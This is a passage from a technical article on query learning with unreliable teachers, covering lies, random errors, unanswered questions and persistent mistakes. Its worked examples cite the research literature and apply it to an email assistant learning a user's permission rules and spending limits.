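An adaptive learner can focus on the candidates still in doubt, but a teacher who may lie in a third of the answers can prevent it from narrowing three candidates to one. Suppose there are 30 questions and the teacher may lie 10 times. Any yes/no question puts at least two of the three candidates on the same side, so the teacher can always give an answer that contradicts at most one. If no candidate is contradicted more than 10 times, all three remain possible. If one reaches 11 contradictions, at most 19 of the 30 answers can contradict the other two, and the teacher can divide these so that neither gets more than 10.

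The strictest rule stops the teacher from saving up lies or using them all at the start. But a teacher who may lie half the time can still keep the learner from identifying the right one of three candidates. The first answer fits at least two of them. Then, whenever a question separates those two, the teacher alternates which one the answer contradicts, so neither is ever contradicted by more than half the answers so far.

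### Reading back what the user said

Dhagat and colleagues describe an adaptive strategy that works for any r below 1/3. In each question, the learner repeats the part of the profile it currently trusts and adds one more setting. In this example, the user wants the assistant to leave newsletters alone and file receipts, but lies in the first answer.

| Question | Answer | What the assistant now trusts |
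|---|---|---|
| Archive newsletters? | yes (a lie) | archive newsletters |
| Archive newsletters and file receipts? | no | archive newsletters |
| Archive newsletters and leave receipts alone? | no | nothing |
| Archive newsletters? | no | nothing |
| Leave newsletters alone? | yes | leave newsletters alone |
| Leave newsletters alone and file receipts? | yes | leave newsletters alone, file receipts |

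The first three answers can't all be true, because a user who wants newsletters archived must want receipts either filed or left alone. The assistant doesn't know which answer is false, so it discards all three and goes back a step. Once it has a complete profile, it uses its remaining questions to ask whether that profile is right. A "no" at this stage cancels the most recent "yes", and after enough cancellations the assistant goes back to an earlier setting.

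Each discarded group has at most three answers and contains at least one lie, so q questions with rq lies lose at most 3rq answers this way. Each step forward takes at most two questions, and the learner needs log N steps. It therefore needs about

q = 2 log N / (1 − 3r)

questions. For 20 settings and r = 10%, that is 58 questions, of which the teacher may answer five falsely. The number rises to 100 at r = 20% and 400 at r = 30%. A learner free to ask any yes/no question could manage with 29 at r = 10%, because a tenth of 29 answers allows only two lies.

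Asking about one setting at a time fails in this version of the game when there are many settings. With 20 settings, at least one gets no more than 5% of the questions, and a teacher who may lie in 10% of the answers can lie every time that setting comes up. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the teacher may then lie more often too. By Dhagat and colleagues' formulas, once the teacher may lie at all, an adaptive interview with r = 10% can settle at most nine settings, and a fixed questionnaire at most six. Threshold questions can find one of a million prices in an adaptive interview, but can distinguish only about six prices in a long fixed questionnaire. With the questions people normally ask, adapting to the answers matters far more than the difference between 1/4 and 1/3 suggests.

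### When some candidates are more likely

Users' preferences aren't spread evenly over a million profiles. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, extended the game to candidates with unequal probabilities. If candidate x has probability μ(x), the best average number of questions is roughly

H + k × H₂

where H is the sum of μ(x) log(1/μ(x)) over all candidates, and H₂ is the sum of μ(x) log log(1/μ(x)). H is the entropy, the average number of yes/no questions' worth of uncertainty about the target. When all candidates are equally likely, the formula reduces to log N + k log log N.

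Suppose half of users have one of 16 common profiles, all equally likely, and the other half are spread evenly over 1,048,576 rarer ones. H is then 13 and H₂ about 3.4, compared with 20 and 4.3 for a million equally likely profiles. The formula leaves out smaller terms that still matter at this size, so these figures give only a rough idea of how many questions are saved.

In this method, the learner arranges the candidates along a line, each with a segment proportional to its probability, and repeatedly asks which half of the remaining stretch contains the target. Without lies, the answers "left" and "right" are about as random as coin flips. But if the target is on the left and the teacher says "right", every true answer from then on will be "left". Ten in a row would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times, so after a long enough run the learner repeats the question just before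 it. At the twentieth question, a run of four or five is roughly long enough, which is why each lie adds about log log N questions.

The method also works if the learner's probabilities are somewhat wrong. If a profile has a 1-in-32 chance of being the target but the learner puts it at 1 in 1,024, finding it takes about five extra questions. A generous limit on lies doesn't add many questions either, because the number added depends mostly on how many lies the teacher actually tells.

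### If the limit or the list is wrong

A learner rarely has a guaranteed limit on a person's mistakes. Someone who errs independently on 8% of questions will make more than five errors in 58 answers about a third of the time, which exceeds the 10% limit. When errors are random, the learner needs a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of certainty. The limit also covers deliberate lies, but a person who gains by lying has no reason to stay within it.

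The learner's list of candidates also has to include the target. Suppose a user wants newsletters archived only on weekdays, but no profile can express this. The user's honest answers may then contradict each other, and the assistant may treat one of them as a lie and settle on a profile the user doesn't want.

Such failures are hard to notice when the learner asks as few questions as possible. With a million candidates and the minimum of 25 questions, 77% of all possible sequences of answers fit some candidate with at most one lie, so even random answers would usually produce a plausible result. With 30 questions, only about 3% would fit, so the learner is much more likely to discover that the limit on lies or the list of candidates is wrong.

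## How many questions are needed when errors are random?

Suppose each of the teacher's answers is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, even when the learner repeats a question. The learner can never be certain of the target, but it can get as close to certainty as needed by asking more questions. The examples below use p = 16%, which is within the range that retests of human answers suggest, and aim for 95% confidence in the whole result.

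### Asking again

The simplest remedy is to repeat each question and accept the majority answer, as *On learning from queries and counterexamples in the presence of noise* (Sakakibara, 1991) proposed. An assistant with 20 yes/no settings needs all 20 majority answers to be right. If each has at most a 1-in-400 chance of being wrong, the chance of any error is at most 5%. Asking each question three times reduces the error rate from 16% to 7%, and asking five times reduces it to 3%. The assistant must ask each question 13 times to get below 1 in 400, for a total of 260 questions instead of 20.

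Many of these questions are unnecessary, because after four identical answers, asking nine more times adds little. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyses a rule that stops asking once one answer is far enough ahead. At p = 16%, each answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.84/0.16, or 5.25. A yes and a no cancel out, so only the lead matters, and a lead of four gives odds of about 760 to 1. Reaching that lead takes just under six questions on average, or about 117 for all 20 settings.

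With either rule, the number of repetitions has to grow with the number of settings, because more majorities could be wrong. A learner that can ask about only one setting at a time can't avoid this. Gu, Li and Xu (2026) study how many noisy questions it takes to establish one fact about n settings in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*. Finding out whether any setting is on takes a number of questions proportional to n, but finding out whether an odd number are on takes a number proportional to n log n, because a mistake about any single setting changes the result. They prove that the extra factor of log n is unavoidable whenever, in an average profile, there are many settings that could each change the result. A learner that knew the whole profile would also know whether an odd number of settings were on, so learning the profile takes at least as many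 questions as finding that out.

If the learner may combine settings in one question, it can instead treat random errors as lies that make up no more than a set share of the answers. Aslam's *Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching* (1995) shows how to convert one problem into the other. For example, with Dhagat and colleagues' read-back strategy and a limit of 23%, the assistant needs about 129 questions. Someone who errs 16% of the time would exceed that limit in about 2% of such interviews.

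### How much one answer can reveal

In a long series of q answers, about 16% will be wrong, but the learner doesn't know which. The number of likely ways to place the errors is roughly 2 to the power qH(p), where

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

is the binary entropy, with logarithms to base 2. Each candidate therefore accounts for about that many answer sequences. As with a fixed number of lies, the sequences for all N candidates have to fit into the 2^q that exist, so q must be at least about

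log N / (1 − H(p))

A perfectly reliable yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information. If each answer has a probability p = 16% of being wrong, the entropy of the errors, H(p), is 0.63 bits. Each answer then carries at most 0.37 bits, so identifying one of a million candidates requires about 55 questions.

A learner that is allowed to fail 5% of the time can slightly lower its average number of questions by skipping about one interview in 20 and guessing. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) includes a version of its algorithm that does this. The lower average doesn't benefit the people whose preferences are guessed.

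### Reweighting instead of eliminating

Ordinary halving discards every candidate that contradicts an answer, so a single wrong answer permanently eliminates the target. A Bayesian search keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability. It asks the question that splits the total probability most evenly. After the answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by 84% if the answer fits that candidate and by 16% if not, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

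Suppose a user lets the assistant spend up to a certain limit without checking first. The limit is $30, but at the start the assistant knows only that it is one of eight equally likely values from $10 to $80. The assistant first asks whether it may spend $50, and the user correctly says no. It then asks about $30, and the user says no by mistake. Finally, it asks about $20, and the user correctly says yes.

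| Spending limit | At the start | After "no" to $50 | After "no" to $30 (wrong) | After "yes" to $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 12.5% | 21% | 39.6% | 11.1% |
| $20 | 12.5% | 21% | 39.6% | 58.3% |
| $30 (correct) | 12.5% | 21% | 7.5% | 11.1% |
| $40 | 12.5% | 21% | 7.5% | 11.1% |
| $50 to $80, each | 12.5% | 4% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

In the second round, for example, the $20 limit fits the answer, so it gets 0.84 × 21%, or 17.6%. The $30 limit doesn't fit, so it gets 0.16 × 21%, or 3.4%. The results for all eight limits add up to 44.6%, so the assistant divides each by 0.446 to make them total 100%.

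Ordinary halving would have stopped after the third answer and settled on $20. The Bayesian search gives $20 a probability of only 58%, so it continues and repeats the $30 question, which now comes closest to splitting the probability evenly. If the user correctly says yes this time, the limits of $20, $30 and $40 become equally likely, since each contradicts exactly one answer. The search continues until one limit reaches a probability of 95%.

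Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2025), in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, prove how long this takes by following the weights before rescaling. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, which doubles and is then multiplied by 84% or 16% after each answer. The target's weight is therefore multiplied by 1.68 after a correct answer and by 0.32 after a wrong one. On average, this amounts to 0.37 doublings per question, exactly the information limit. The total weight of the wrong candidates doesn't grow on average, because the questions split the weight evenly. (If no question does, the learner chooses at random between the two closest, with suitable odds.) With a million candidates, the target needs a weight of about 20 million to outweigh the rest by enough, which is 24.3 doublings or 66 questions. With an allowance for bad luck, the average is at most

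(log N + log(1/δ) + 3) / (1 − H(p))

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The table compares this bound with the information limit for a million candidates, and with asking about 20 settings separately until one answer has a sufficient lead.

| Error rate | Information limit | Bayesian search, average at most | One setting at a time, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 33 | 46 | 71 |
| 16% | 55 | 75 | 117 |
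| 30% | 168 | 230 | 399 |
| 40% | 686 | 938 | 1,493 |

The method is much older than this proof. Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov published a version in Russian in 1974. Their bound at p = 16% is 73 questions, slightly better than the one here, but it is worse when errors are rarer than one in nine. Computer scientists overlooked their work for decades, and Ben Or and Hassidim (2008) rediscovered essentially the same algorithm in *The Bayesian learner is optimal for noisy binary search*. Dereniowski and colleagues identified two gaps in that paper's proof. One is that the proof sorts the questions by position and then treats the answers as independent, although each question's position depends on earlier answers.

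Gu and Xu have since found upper and lower bounds that match as the list of candidates grows:

(1 − δ) log N / (1 − H(p)) + 2 log(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/p))

The first term is the number of questions needed to find the target, and the second is roughly the number needed to check it against its neighbours on either side. For the million candidates, these are 52 and 5 questions, although the formula omits smaller terms that still matter at this size.

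### Rules that have no order

Spending limits can be put in order, so there is usually a question that splits the probability almost evenly. Permission rules often can't be ordered this way, so there may be no such question. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) extends the Bayesian method to rules in general and gives conditions under which it still needs only a constant times log(N/δ) questions. One condition is that the learner can get from any question to any other through a series of small steps, each changing the answer of only one candidate rule. Then, if no question splits the probability almost evenly, there will be two neighbouring questions where the probability strongly favours "yes" for one and "no" for the other, and the learner asks one of them at random. Rules that give each feature a weight and permit an action if the total is high enough can meet these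 conditions.

The constant in Nowak's proof is large, so at p = 16% the proof guarantees 95% confidence for a million candidates only after about 250 questions, hardly fewer than the 260 for majority voting. The guarantee improves on majority voting mainly for much longer lists of candidates, though the algorithm may need far fewer questions in practice than the proof guarantees.

### When close questions are harder

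As with Lang and Baum's digits, a search that keeps splitting the remaining candidates soon reaches questions too close for people to answer consistently. In 2007, Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg proposed a more modest goal for such cases, which Gretta and Price also adopt. In the spending example, the chance that the user says yes falls as the amount rises, and the learner only has to find an amount near the point where that chance crosses 50%, with a tolerance of ε on either side.

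Karp and Kleinberg proved that finding one of N amounts with a tolerance of ε takes on the order of log N / ε² questions. Gretta and Price's more exact formula gives about 690 questions for a million amounts and a tolerance of ten percentage points in the worst case, when the user answers correctly only 60% of the time at every amount. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of questions. Asking better questions can't avoid this growth with 1/ε², and a lower bound in *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* (2026) confirms this for answers that are barely better than chance.

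Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms avoid the extra factor that repetition adds to the number of questions. But Gretta and Price estimate that these algorithms would outperform plain repetition only on lists whose length is a number with more than a billion digits. In Gretta and Price's tests, with a tolerance of ten points and at least 1,000 candidates, repetition outperformed both algorithms. Gretta and Price's own algorithm did better than repetition, which needed 2.3 times as many questions for a billion candidates.

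The same square appears when a learner compares two options under the Bradley–Terry model. If their utilities differ by d, the odds that the teacher picks the better one are e^d to 1, so each answer shifts the logarithm of the learner's odds by d. The learner needs a lead of about ln(1/δ)/d answers. When d is small, the better option gains only about d/2 answers per comparison on average, so the total is about

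2 ln(1/δ) / d²

| Utility gap | Chance of picking the better option | Average comparisons for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 22 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 136 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 544 |

These figures come from Gu and Xu's stopping rule. They assume that the size of the gap is known and that the learner only has to find out which option is better. In practice, both are usually unknown.

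### Choosing well is cheaper

Hundreds of comparisons are rarely worthwhile for a gap of 0.1, because choosing the worse option loses only 0.1 units. If the learner asks 25 times and goes with the majority, it will still pick the worse option about 40% of the time, but the average loss is 0.04 units. With a larger gap, a mistake means a larger loss but is less likely. The average loss after 25 comparisons is at most 0.07 units whatever the gap, so the learner can use this rule without knowing the gap.

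*On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) shows that finding the best of K options takes a number of noisy comparisons proportional to K, while sorting them takes a number proportional to K log K. Suppose an overseer compares 100 drafts and errs 10% of the time, however close in quality the drafts are. Gu and Xu's formula gives about 1,500 comparisons for sorting all 100. A knockout tournament can find the best draft with 99% confidence in about 370 comparisons if each match continues until one draft leads by three. The best draft has to win at most seven matches, and mistakes in matches between other drafts don't matter.

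If errors follow the Bradley–Terry curve, the difference is even larger. To produce a full ranking, the learner must tell apart every pair of neighbouring drafts, including those near the bottom that are almost equally bad. A learner that only has to find a good draft can stop when the remaining drafts are too close for the choice to matter much. Regan and Boutilier's method does this using bounds on the possible loss.

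### What breaks the guarantees

All these methods need an estimate of p, and if it is too low, the risk of a mistake can be much higher than calculated. An assistant that assumes an error rate of 8% will stop asking about each setting once one answer leads by three, and will calculate a 1.3% risk of any mistake in the 20-setting profile. If the user errs 16% of the time, the risk is actually 13%. Nowak's guarantee requires the assumed rate to be higher than the true one, and if the true rate is 16%, the guarantee is strongest when the learner assumes about 30%. However, a higher assumed rate requires more questions, and assuming 25% instead of 16% would raise the average interview from 117 questions to about 176.

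A learner can try to estimate a safe upper limit on the error rate by checking how often the answers disagree with each candidate rule. If the best rule disagrees with 16% of a large sample, the error rate is probably close to 16%. But *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) points out that this procedure can set the limit too low if, by chance, some rule disagrees with far fewer answers in the sample than it normally would.

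Users may make more errors as they tire, so an estimate of their error rate can become out of date during the interview. If the rate rises from 16% to 30%, each answer carries 0.12 bits instead of 0.37. A lead of four is then wrong 3.3% of the time, 25 times as often as an assistant still assuming 16% would expect. Tired people may also make the same mistake several times in a row. For example, a user who has started clicking "allow" without reading will immediately give four matching answers. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) analyses searches in which earlier errors can predict later ones, and finds that the learner has to evaluate repeated checks as a whole sequence rather than separately. Spreading repetitions over several days may make the errors more independent, but it also gives the user's preferences time to change.

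Repeating a question doesn't help with persistent errors. If a user has an independent 10% chance of misunderstanding each of 20 settings, the chance that they understand all of them is about 12%, however many times the assistant asks.

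## What can be learned when some questions go unanswered?

Some questions get no answer however often the learner repeats them. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (Angluin and Slonim, 1994) gives the example of a program learning to recognise verbs. It asks the teacher whether "running" is a verb in the sentence "Tom is running back for his school football team". The word is a verb if Tom is hurrying back on the team's behalf, but not if running back is his position. Without more context, the teacher can only answer "I don't know".

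An unanswered question does less harm than a wrong answer, because the learner can identify which answers are missing and rely on the rest. The amount of harm depends on whether other questions can supply the missing information and on how the learner must handle cases the teacher couldn't judge.

### Gaps in random places

Angluin and Slonim assume that the teacher is permanently unable to judge a random share p of all cases. They also assume that all its definite answers and its answers to equivalence queries are correct. A teacher who can't judge a case can still supply it as a counterexample, because events sometimes reveal the truth. For example, a user who couldn't say whether the assistant may decline a meeting might be quite sure once it has declined one.

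In Angluin's original method for monotone DNF, the learner has reached a term of the rule when every further removal gets a "no". If some removals get "I don't know" instead, the current case may not be a term. Angluin and Slonim's learner adds it to the hypothesis anyway, along with every case the user couldn't judge during the removals. Wrong additions make the hypothesis too permissive until later counterexamples remove them.

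Suppose half of all cases go unanswered. A round of this search fails only if the learner stops with two or more features still to remove before reaching a term. Removing either of those two features would still leave a permitted case, so the user must have been unable to judge both resulting cases, which has probability 1/4. Counting every point where the learner might get stuck, the chance of failure is still below 1/2. A rule with m terms therefore takes at most 2m rounds on average, and the total number of queries is on the order of mn².

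Learning a five-term rule over 20 features then takes ten rounds of at most 210 membership queries each, compared with 100 queries in total when the user can judge every case. About 1,000 of the 2,100 queries may go unanswered, and in the worst case each unanswered query leaves a wrong guess that takes a separate counterexample to correct. The learner therefore relies much more on equivalence queries, which Angluin doubted people could answer.

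The learner has to search more cases when more questions go unanswered. If 90% go unanswered, it must check cases with up to four fewer features than its current one, instead of just one fewer. Starting from a case with all 20 features, that is 6,195 cases instead of 20. Bshouty and Eiron (2002), in *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer Membership Queries*, found an algorithm that avoids this growth. It takes on the order of (mn/(1 − p))² queries, so going from 90% unanswered to 99% multiplies the bound by 100, however many features there are. They also explain why a much better algorithm is unlikely. If the share of answered questions shrinks fast enough as rules get larger, the learner effectively has only equivalence queries, which Angluin had proved are not enough to learn monotone DNF efficiently.

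When answers are missing at random, it is also possible to learn some rules that contain a "not", such as the rule of the user who objects to the ninth repetition of a familiar action. *Learning k-term DNF Formulas with an Incomplete Oracle*, by Goldman and Mathais, gives an efficient algorithm for such rules when the number of terms is fixed.

The questions people can't answer are probably not random, however. Angluin and Slonim acknowledged that a teacher may be less certain near the border of a concept, but they expected this to be hard to model and harder to analyse. Their proof depends on the unanswerable cases being scattered, so that a case the teacher can't judge usually has neighbours the teacher can judge. If Lang and Baum's volunteers had been allowed to answer "I don't know", they might well have done so for every blurred image between a 5 and a 7.

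### Gaps in the worst places

Unanswered questions can do far more harm when an adversary chooses them. Suppose the user can't judge any action that is both reversible and free, and the rule permits only actions that have both features and some others. Every membership query then gets either "no" or "I don't know", so the learner must rely on equivalence queries. Angluin and Slonim point out that it may need exponentially many of them, even though the user can judge three-quarters of all cases.

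Angluin and colleagues therefore limit the number of omissions, ℓ, instead of their share, and let the adversary place them anywhere. Their procedure, Delimit, starts from a permitted case and narrows down where a term could be. They demonstrate it on a rule over four features that depends only on the first two. For the email assistant, this would be (undoable AND free).

The assistant again starts from the approved newsletter and removes features one at a time. When the answer is "I don't know", it records the case and also searches below it. In the table, the digits stand for undoable, free, small and familiar, in that order.

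| Case | Features | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | all four | yes |
| 0111 | free, small, familiar | no |
| 1011 | undoable, small, familiar | don't know |
| 1101 | undoable, free, familiar | yes, so the search restarts here |
| 0101 | free, familiar | no |
| 1001 | undoable, familiar | don't know |
| 1100 | undoable, free | don't know |
| 1000 | undoable | don't know |
| 0100 | free | don't know |
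| 0001 | familiar | no |
| 0000 | none | no |

The lowest case with a definite "yes" is 1101. The real term could be 1101 or any of the four unanswered cases below it, which leaves five candidates.

The assistant now searches upwards. The user refused an action that was both free and familiar. Because the rule is monotone, "free" can't be enough by itself, so the assistant drops 0100. To check whether "undoable" is enough, it asks about an action that is undoable and small (1010). If the user says no, it drops 1000 as well. The remaining candidates are "undoable and free", "undoable and familiar", and "undoable, free and familiar".

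Next, the assistant asks about an action that is undoable, free and small but unfamiliar (1110). A "yes" leaves only "undoable and free", because both other candidates require familiarity. But if the user can't judge this case either, all three candidates still fit every definite answer.

An omission can force the learner to ask about all n neighbours of a case, meaning those that differ from it in one feature. At least one of these has already come up, so each omission costs at most n queries, including the unanswered one. Learning a rule with a single term takes at most

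nℓ + n + 1

membership queries, without any equivalence queries. With 20 features and ten omissions, the total is 221, compared with 21 if the user can judge everything.

Angluin and colleagues also prove that extra queries of this kind are unavoidable. Suppose the rule requires 18 of the 20 features, and the user can't judge any of the 21 cases that have 19 or 20 features. Of the 190 cases with exactly 18 features, only one satisfies the rule, and a "no" to any of the others rules out only that case. The learner may need 189 queries to find the right one, not counting any that go unanswered. The upper bound for 21 omissions is 441 queries.

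### When each gap doubles the work

Delimit can work around omissions because the cases in a monotone rule constrain one another. For other kinds of rule, the learner may have no better option than trial and error. Whenever a question goes unanswered, it can run two copies of its method, one assuming "yes" and the other "no". If the method takes m queries with complete answers, and ℓ questions go unanswered, the copies together need at most 2^ℓ(m − ℓ + 1) + ℓ − 1 queries. For m = 20 and ℓ = 5, the bound is 516 queries.

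Angluin and colleagues constructed a problem in which hardly any improvement on this is possible. Imagine 512 lockers in 32 rows of 16. The assistant may open exactly one of them, and five on/off switches spell out the number of its row in binary. If the user answers everything, the assistant asks about the five switches and then about 15 of the lockers in that row, for a total of 20 queries. If the user doesn't know how any switch is set, all 512 lockers are possible and each "no" eliminates only one. The number of queries rises to

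2^ℓ(m − ℓ + 1) − 1 = 511

Equivalence queries don't help if every hypothesis, like the target, must permit exactly one locker, because the user can always reply that the locker in the hypothesis is the wrong one.

The problem becomes easy if the assistant may propose any rule. It can propose that every switch is off and that it may not open any locker, even though it knows this is false. The counterexample must then be either a switch that is on or the right locker, which also reveals the row. There are only five switches to correct, so the assistant finds the locker after at most six equivalence queries. Angluin and colleagues cite a general theorem by Auer and Long, which shows that membership queries in this setting can reduce the total number of queries only by a constant factor. Losing membership queries therefore can't cause an exponential increase. However, the user has to be able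 to correct a policy that nobody would want.

Randomly missing answers also cause exponential growth in a version of the locker problem. The tolerance that Angluin and Slonim proved depends on the rules being monotone, which means one case gives information about others.

### Must the learner settle what the teacher cannot?

Angluin and colleagues define two standards of success. Nonstrict success requires the final hypothesis to match the target only on cases that the teacher didn't answer with "I don't know". Under this standard, if people can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, the program may choose either. Strict success requires a match on every case, including those the teacher couldn't judge.

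For a five-term rule over 20 features with ten omissions, a learner that uses Delimit needs at most 300 membership queries under either standard. It needs at most 6 equivalence queries for nonstrict success. Strict success takes at most 16, because each wrong guess about an unanswered case may need a correction. Any nonstrict method can achieve strict success by restarting whenever a counterexample reveals the answer to an earlier omission, which multiplies the number of queries by about ℓ.

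The distinction also explains why an adversary who hides a quarter of the cases can make learning so hard. Under the nonstrict standard, the learner could succeed immediately by proposing that nothing is permitted, since this agrees with every definite answer. It needs exponentially many questions only because the strict standard also requires it to settle the cases that the user couldn't judge.

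But an assistant that acts on its own needs more than nonstrict success. In the Delimit example, if the user can't judge 1110, any of the three candidates meets the nonstrict standard. One of them, "undoable and familiar", would let the assistant spend money on a familiar, refundable purchase, which the user's real rule forbids. The narrowest candidate is safer because it permits only the two kinds of action the user has approved. However, the assistant would then never do some things the user would have welcomed.

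In *Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (Frazier, Goldman and colleagues, 1994), the learner's final hypothesis must sort cases into "yes", "no" and "don't know" as the teacher does. An assistant could use the "don't know" category as a list of actions to check with the user before taking them.

The teacher is not allowed to say "I don't know" when their other answers imply an answer. The user in the Delimit example breaks this rule by refusing an action that is free and familiar but saying "I don't know" about one that is only free.

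A consistently ignorant teacher answers like someone undecided between several rules, saying "yes" if every rule permits the case, "no" if none does, and "I don't know" if only some do. For example, a user torn between (undoable AND free) and (undoable AND familiar) can't judge an undoable action that has only one of the other two features. With four features, this leaves four cases open, and with 20 it leaves 262,144, a quarter of the total. A bound that grows with every omission would therefore be useless, but the two rules describe all the gaps in a few words. According to Angluin and colleagues, Frazier and colleagues' algorithms can efficiently learn the gaps of a teacher torn between a fixed number of monotone DNF rules.

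Learning which questions will go unanswered isn't always so easy. A learner can efficiently learn combinations of Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if this and this, then that", from a teacher who answers every question. Frazier and colleagues proved that when some questions go unanswered, this becomes as hard as learning DNF rules that may contain "not", for which no efficient method was known at the time.

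In a related model, from *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), the learner may predict several labels for a case, even when the teacher has said nothing about it. The true rule may also allow more than one label. A prediction is correct if it includes the right label and none that the true rule excludes, so the learner can't simply predict several labels every time.

### What people mean when they can't decide

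These theorems hold whatever the teacher's reason for not answering. For a system that learns preferences, the reason can change what it should infer.

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 had to choose a patient, while a second group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin. Everyone answered the same 15 questions, and the second group chose the coin 30% of the time.

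Researchers commonly either leave such answers out or count each one as half a vote for each patient. Neither method reproduced the choices of the group that had no coin option.

| Group and method | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| No coin | 83% |
| Coin available, flips left out | 89% |
| Coin available, flips split evenly | 77% |

If people who wanted to flip a coin chose at random when they had to pick a patient, the first and third figures would match. The difference suggests they would pick the more popular patient about 71% of the time, so many of them probably leaned one way. McElfresh and colleagues found both mismatches statistically significant. But their chi-squared test assumes independent votes, and each person cast 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the test implies.

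The way undecided answers are handled can change the outcome of a vote. In McElfresh and colleagues' illustration, 16 people favor X over Y by 10 votes to 6 when they must choose. When they may abstain, X gets four votes, Y gets five, and seven people are undecided. Splitting those seven evenly makes Y the winner, even though six of them would have voted for X if they had to choose.

Forced choices can mislead a learner too. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. A learner that assumed the Bradley–Terry model and saw only the forced choices would infer from the near-unanimity that one drink a week makes a large difference in utility, when most people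 apparently didn't want it to decide who got the kidney.

One remedy is to include indecision in the model. If d is the difference in utility between the options and λ measures how readily a person declines to choose, the simplest version gives

P(undecided) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^(−d))

With λ = 1, a person is undecided 58% of the time between equal options, 27% of the time when the gap is two units, and 12% when it is three, so an "I don't know" answer is evidence that the options are close.

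This version assumes that people are undecided only because the options are similar. They may also hesitate because both options are attractive, because neither is good enough, or because each is better in some way. McElfresh and colleagues compared these explanations in a second survey, in which 132 people judged 40 pairs of patients each. The model based on similarity fitted best for 27% of the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, and a model in which people hesitate between two attractive options fitted best for 21%. A general-purpose neural network, which can't be used to explain why people hesitate, fitted best for another 28%.

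The models were hard to tell apart when fitted to only 20 answers per person. Models based on either explanation typically assigned a probability of about 43% to a person's remaining answers, compared with 41% for a standard choice model and 33% for random guessing. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that people hesitate for different reasons than it is of any one person's reasons.

When a user can't choose between two draft replies, an assistant that needs to know why may have to ask. A user who likes both will be happy with either, but one who dislikes both needs a third draft.

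## What can be learned when a wrong answer never changes?

An "I don't know" shows the learner where information is missing, but a consistent wrong answer does not. Suppose a user believes that labelling a message also moves it out of the inbox. When the assistant asks whether it may label the whole inbox, the user refuses. The user will refuse again tomorrow for the same reason, so repeating the question only makes the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

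Repeating a question also fails when the answers vary but are usually wrong. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, asked a language model whether certain binary numbers were divisible by three, collecting 30 replies per number. For several numbers, most of the replies were wrong. If each reply has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority of 25 replies is wrong 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 replies is wrong 98% of the time.

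The learner needs other evidence, either from related questions or from a counterexample. Related questions can expose an error because their answers must be consistent. For example, if a user's rule is monotone and allows the assistant to permanently empty the whole trash, it must also allow the assistant to permanently delete a single message. If the user says yes to the first and no to the second, one of those answers must be wrong, although the learner can't yet tell which.

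Methods that assume a perfect teacher don't use such clues. Kriķis (1998), in *Learning from Different Teachers and Imperfect Queries*, warns that these methods often can't tolerate even one error. They may output a wrong rule, run forever or crash.

### Starting again after a contradiction

Angluin and colleagues studied "malicious membership queries". An adversary picks a limited number of cases, ℓ, and the teacher always answers membership queries about those cases wrongly, but answers all equivalence queries correctly.

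The LearnAnyway algorithm runs an ordinary learner, one designed for perfect answers. It keeps a list of every counterexample so far and another of every answer to a membership query. When the ordinary learner makes a membership query, LearnAnyway first looks for the case among the counterexamples, and asks the teacher only if it isn't there. If a new counterexample contradicts a recorded answer, that answer was a lie. LearnAnyway then discards everything except the counterexamples and restarts the ordinary learner.

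Suppose the user's real rule is (undoable AND free), and their false belief about labels causes one wrong answer. The ordinary learner is Angluin's term-by-term method. The four digits again show whether an action is undoable, free, small and familiar, so 1100 represents labelling the whole inbox for the first time.

| Step | The assistant's query | The user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is nothing permitted? | wrong, 1111 is permitted |
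| 2 | 1110? | yes |
| 3 | 1100? | no (a lie) |
| 4 | 1010? 0110? | no to both |
| 5 | Is the rule "undoable, free and small"? | wrong, 1101 is permitted |
| 6 | 1001? 0101? | no to both |
| 7 | Is it "undoable, free, and either small or familiar"? | wrong, 1100 is permitted |
| | *The assistant restarts, keeping the three counterexamples* | |
| 8 | Is nothing permitted? | wrong, 1111 is permitted |
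| 9 | 1110? | yes |
| 10 | (1100 is on the list as permitted, so there is no need to ask) | |
| 11 | 1000? 0100? | no to both |
| 12 | Is the rule "undoable and free"? | yes |

Because of the lie, the assistant needs five equivalence queries and nine membership queries instead of two and four. By step 7, the assistant has correctly learned the rule that the user's answers describe. That rule differs from the real one only in the case the user lied about, so the user has no other counterexample to give.

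At each restart, the assistant adds a wrongly answered case to the list of counterexamples and never asks about it again. After ℓ restarts, the user has no lies left, so there can be at most ℓ + 1 stages. Angluin and colleagues state the limit as L + 1, where L is the number of wrongly answered cases plus their total length. They include the length because some targets, such as finite automata, classify sequences of any length.

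### When a lie breaks the form of the rule

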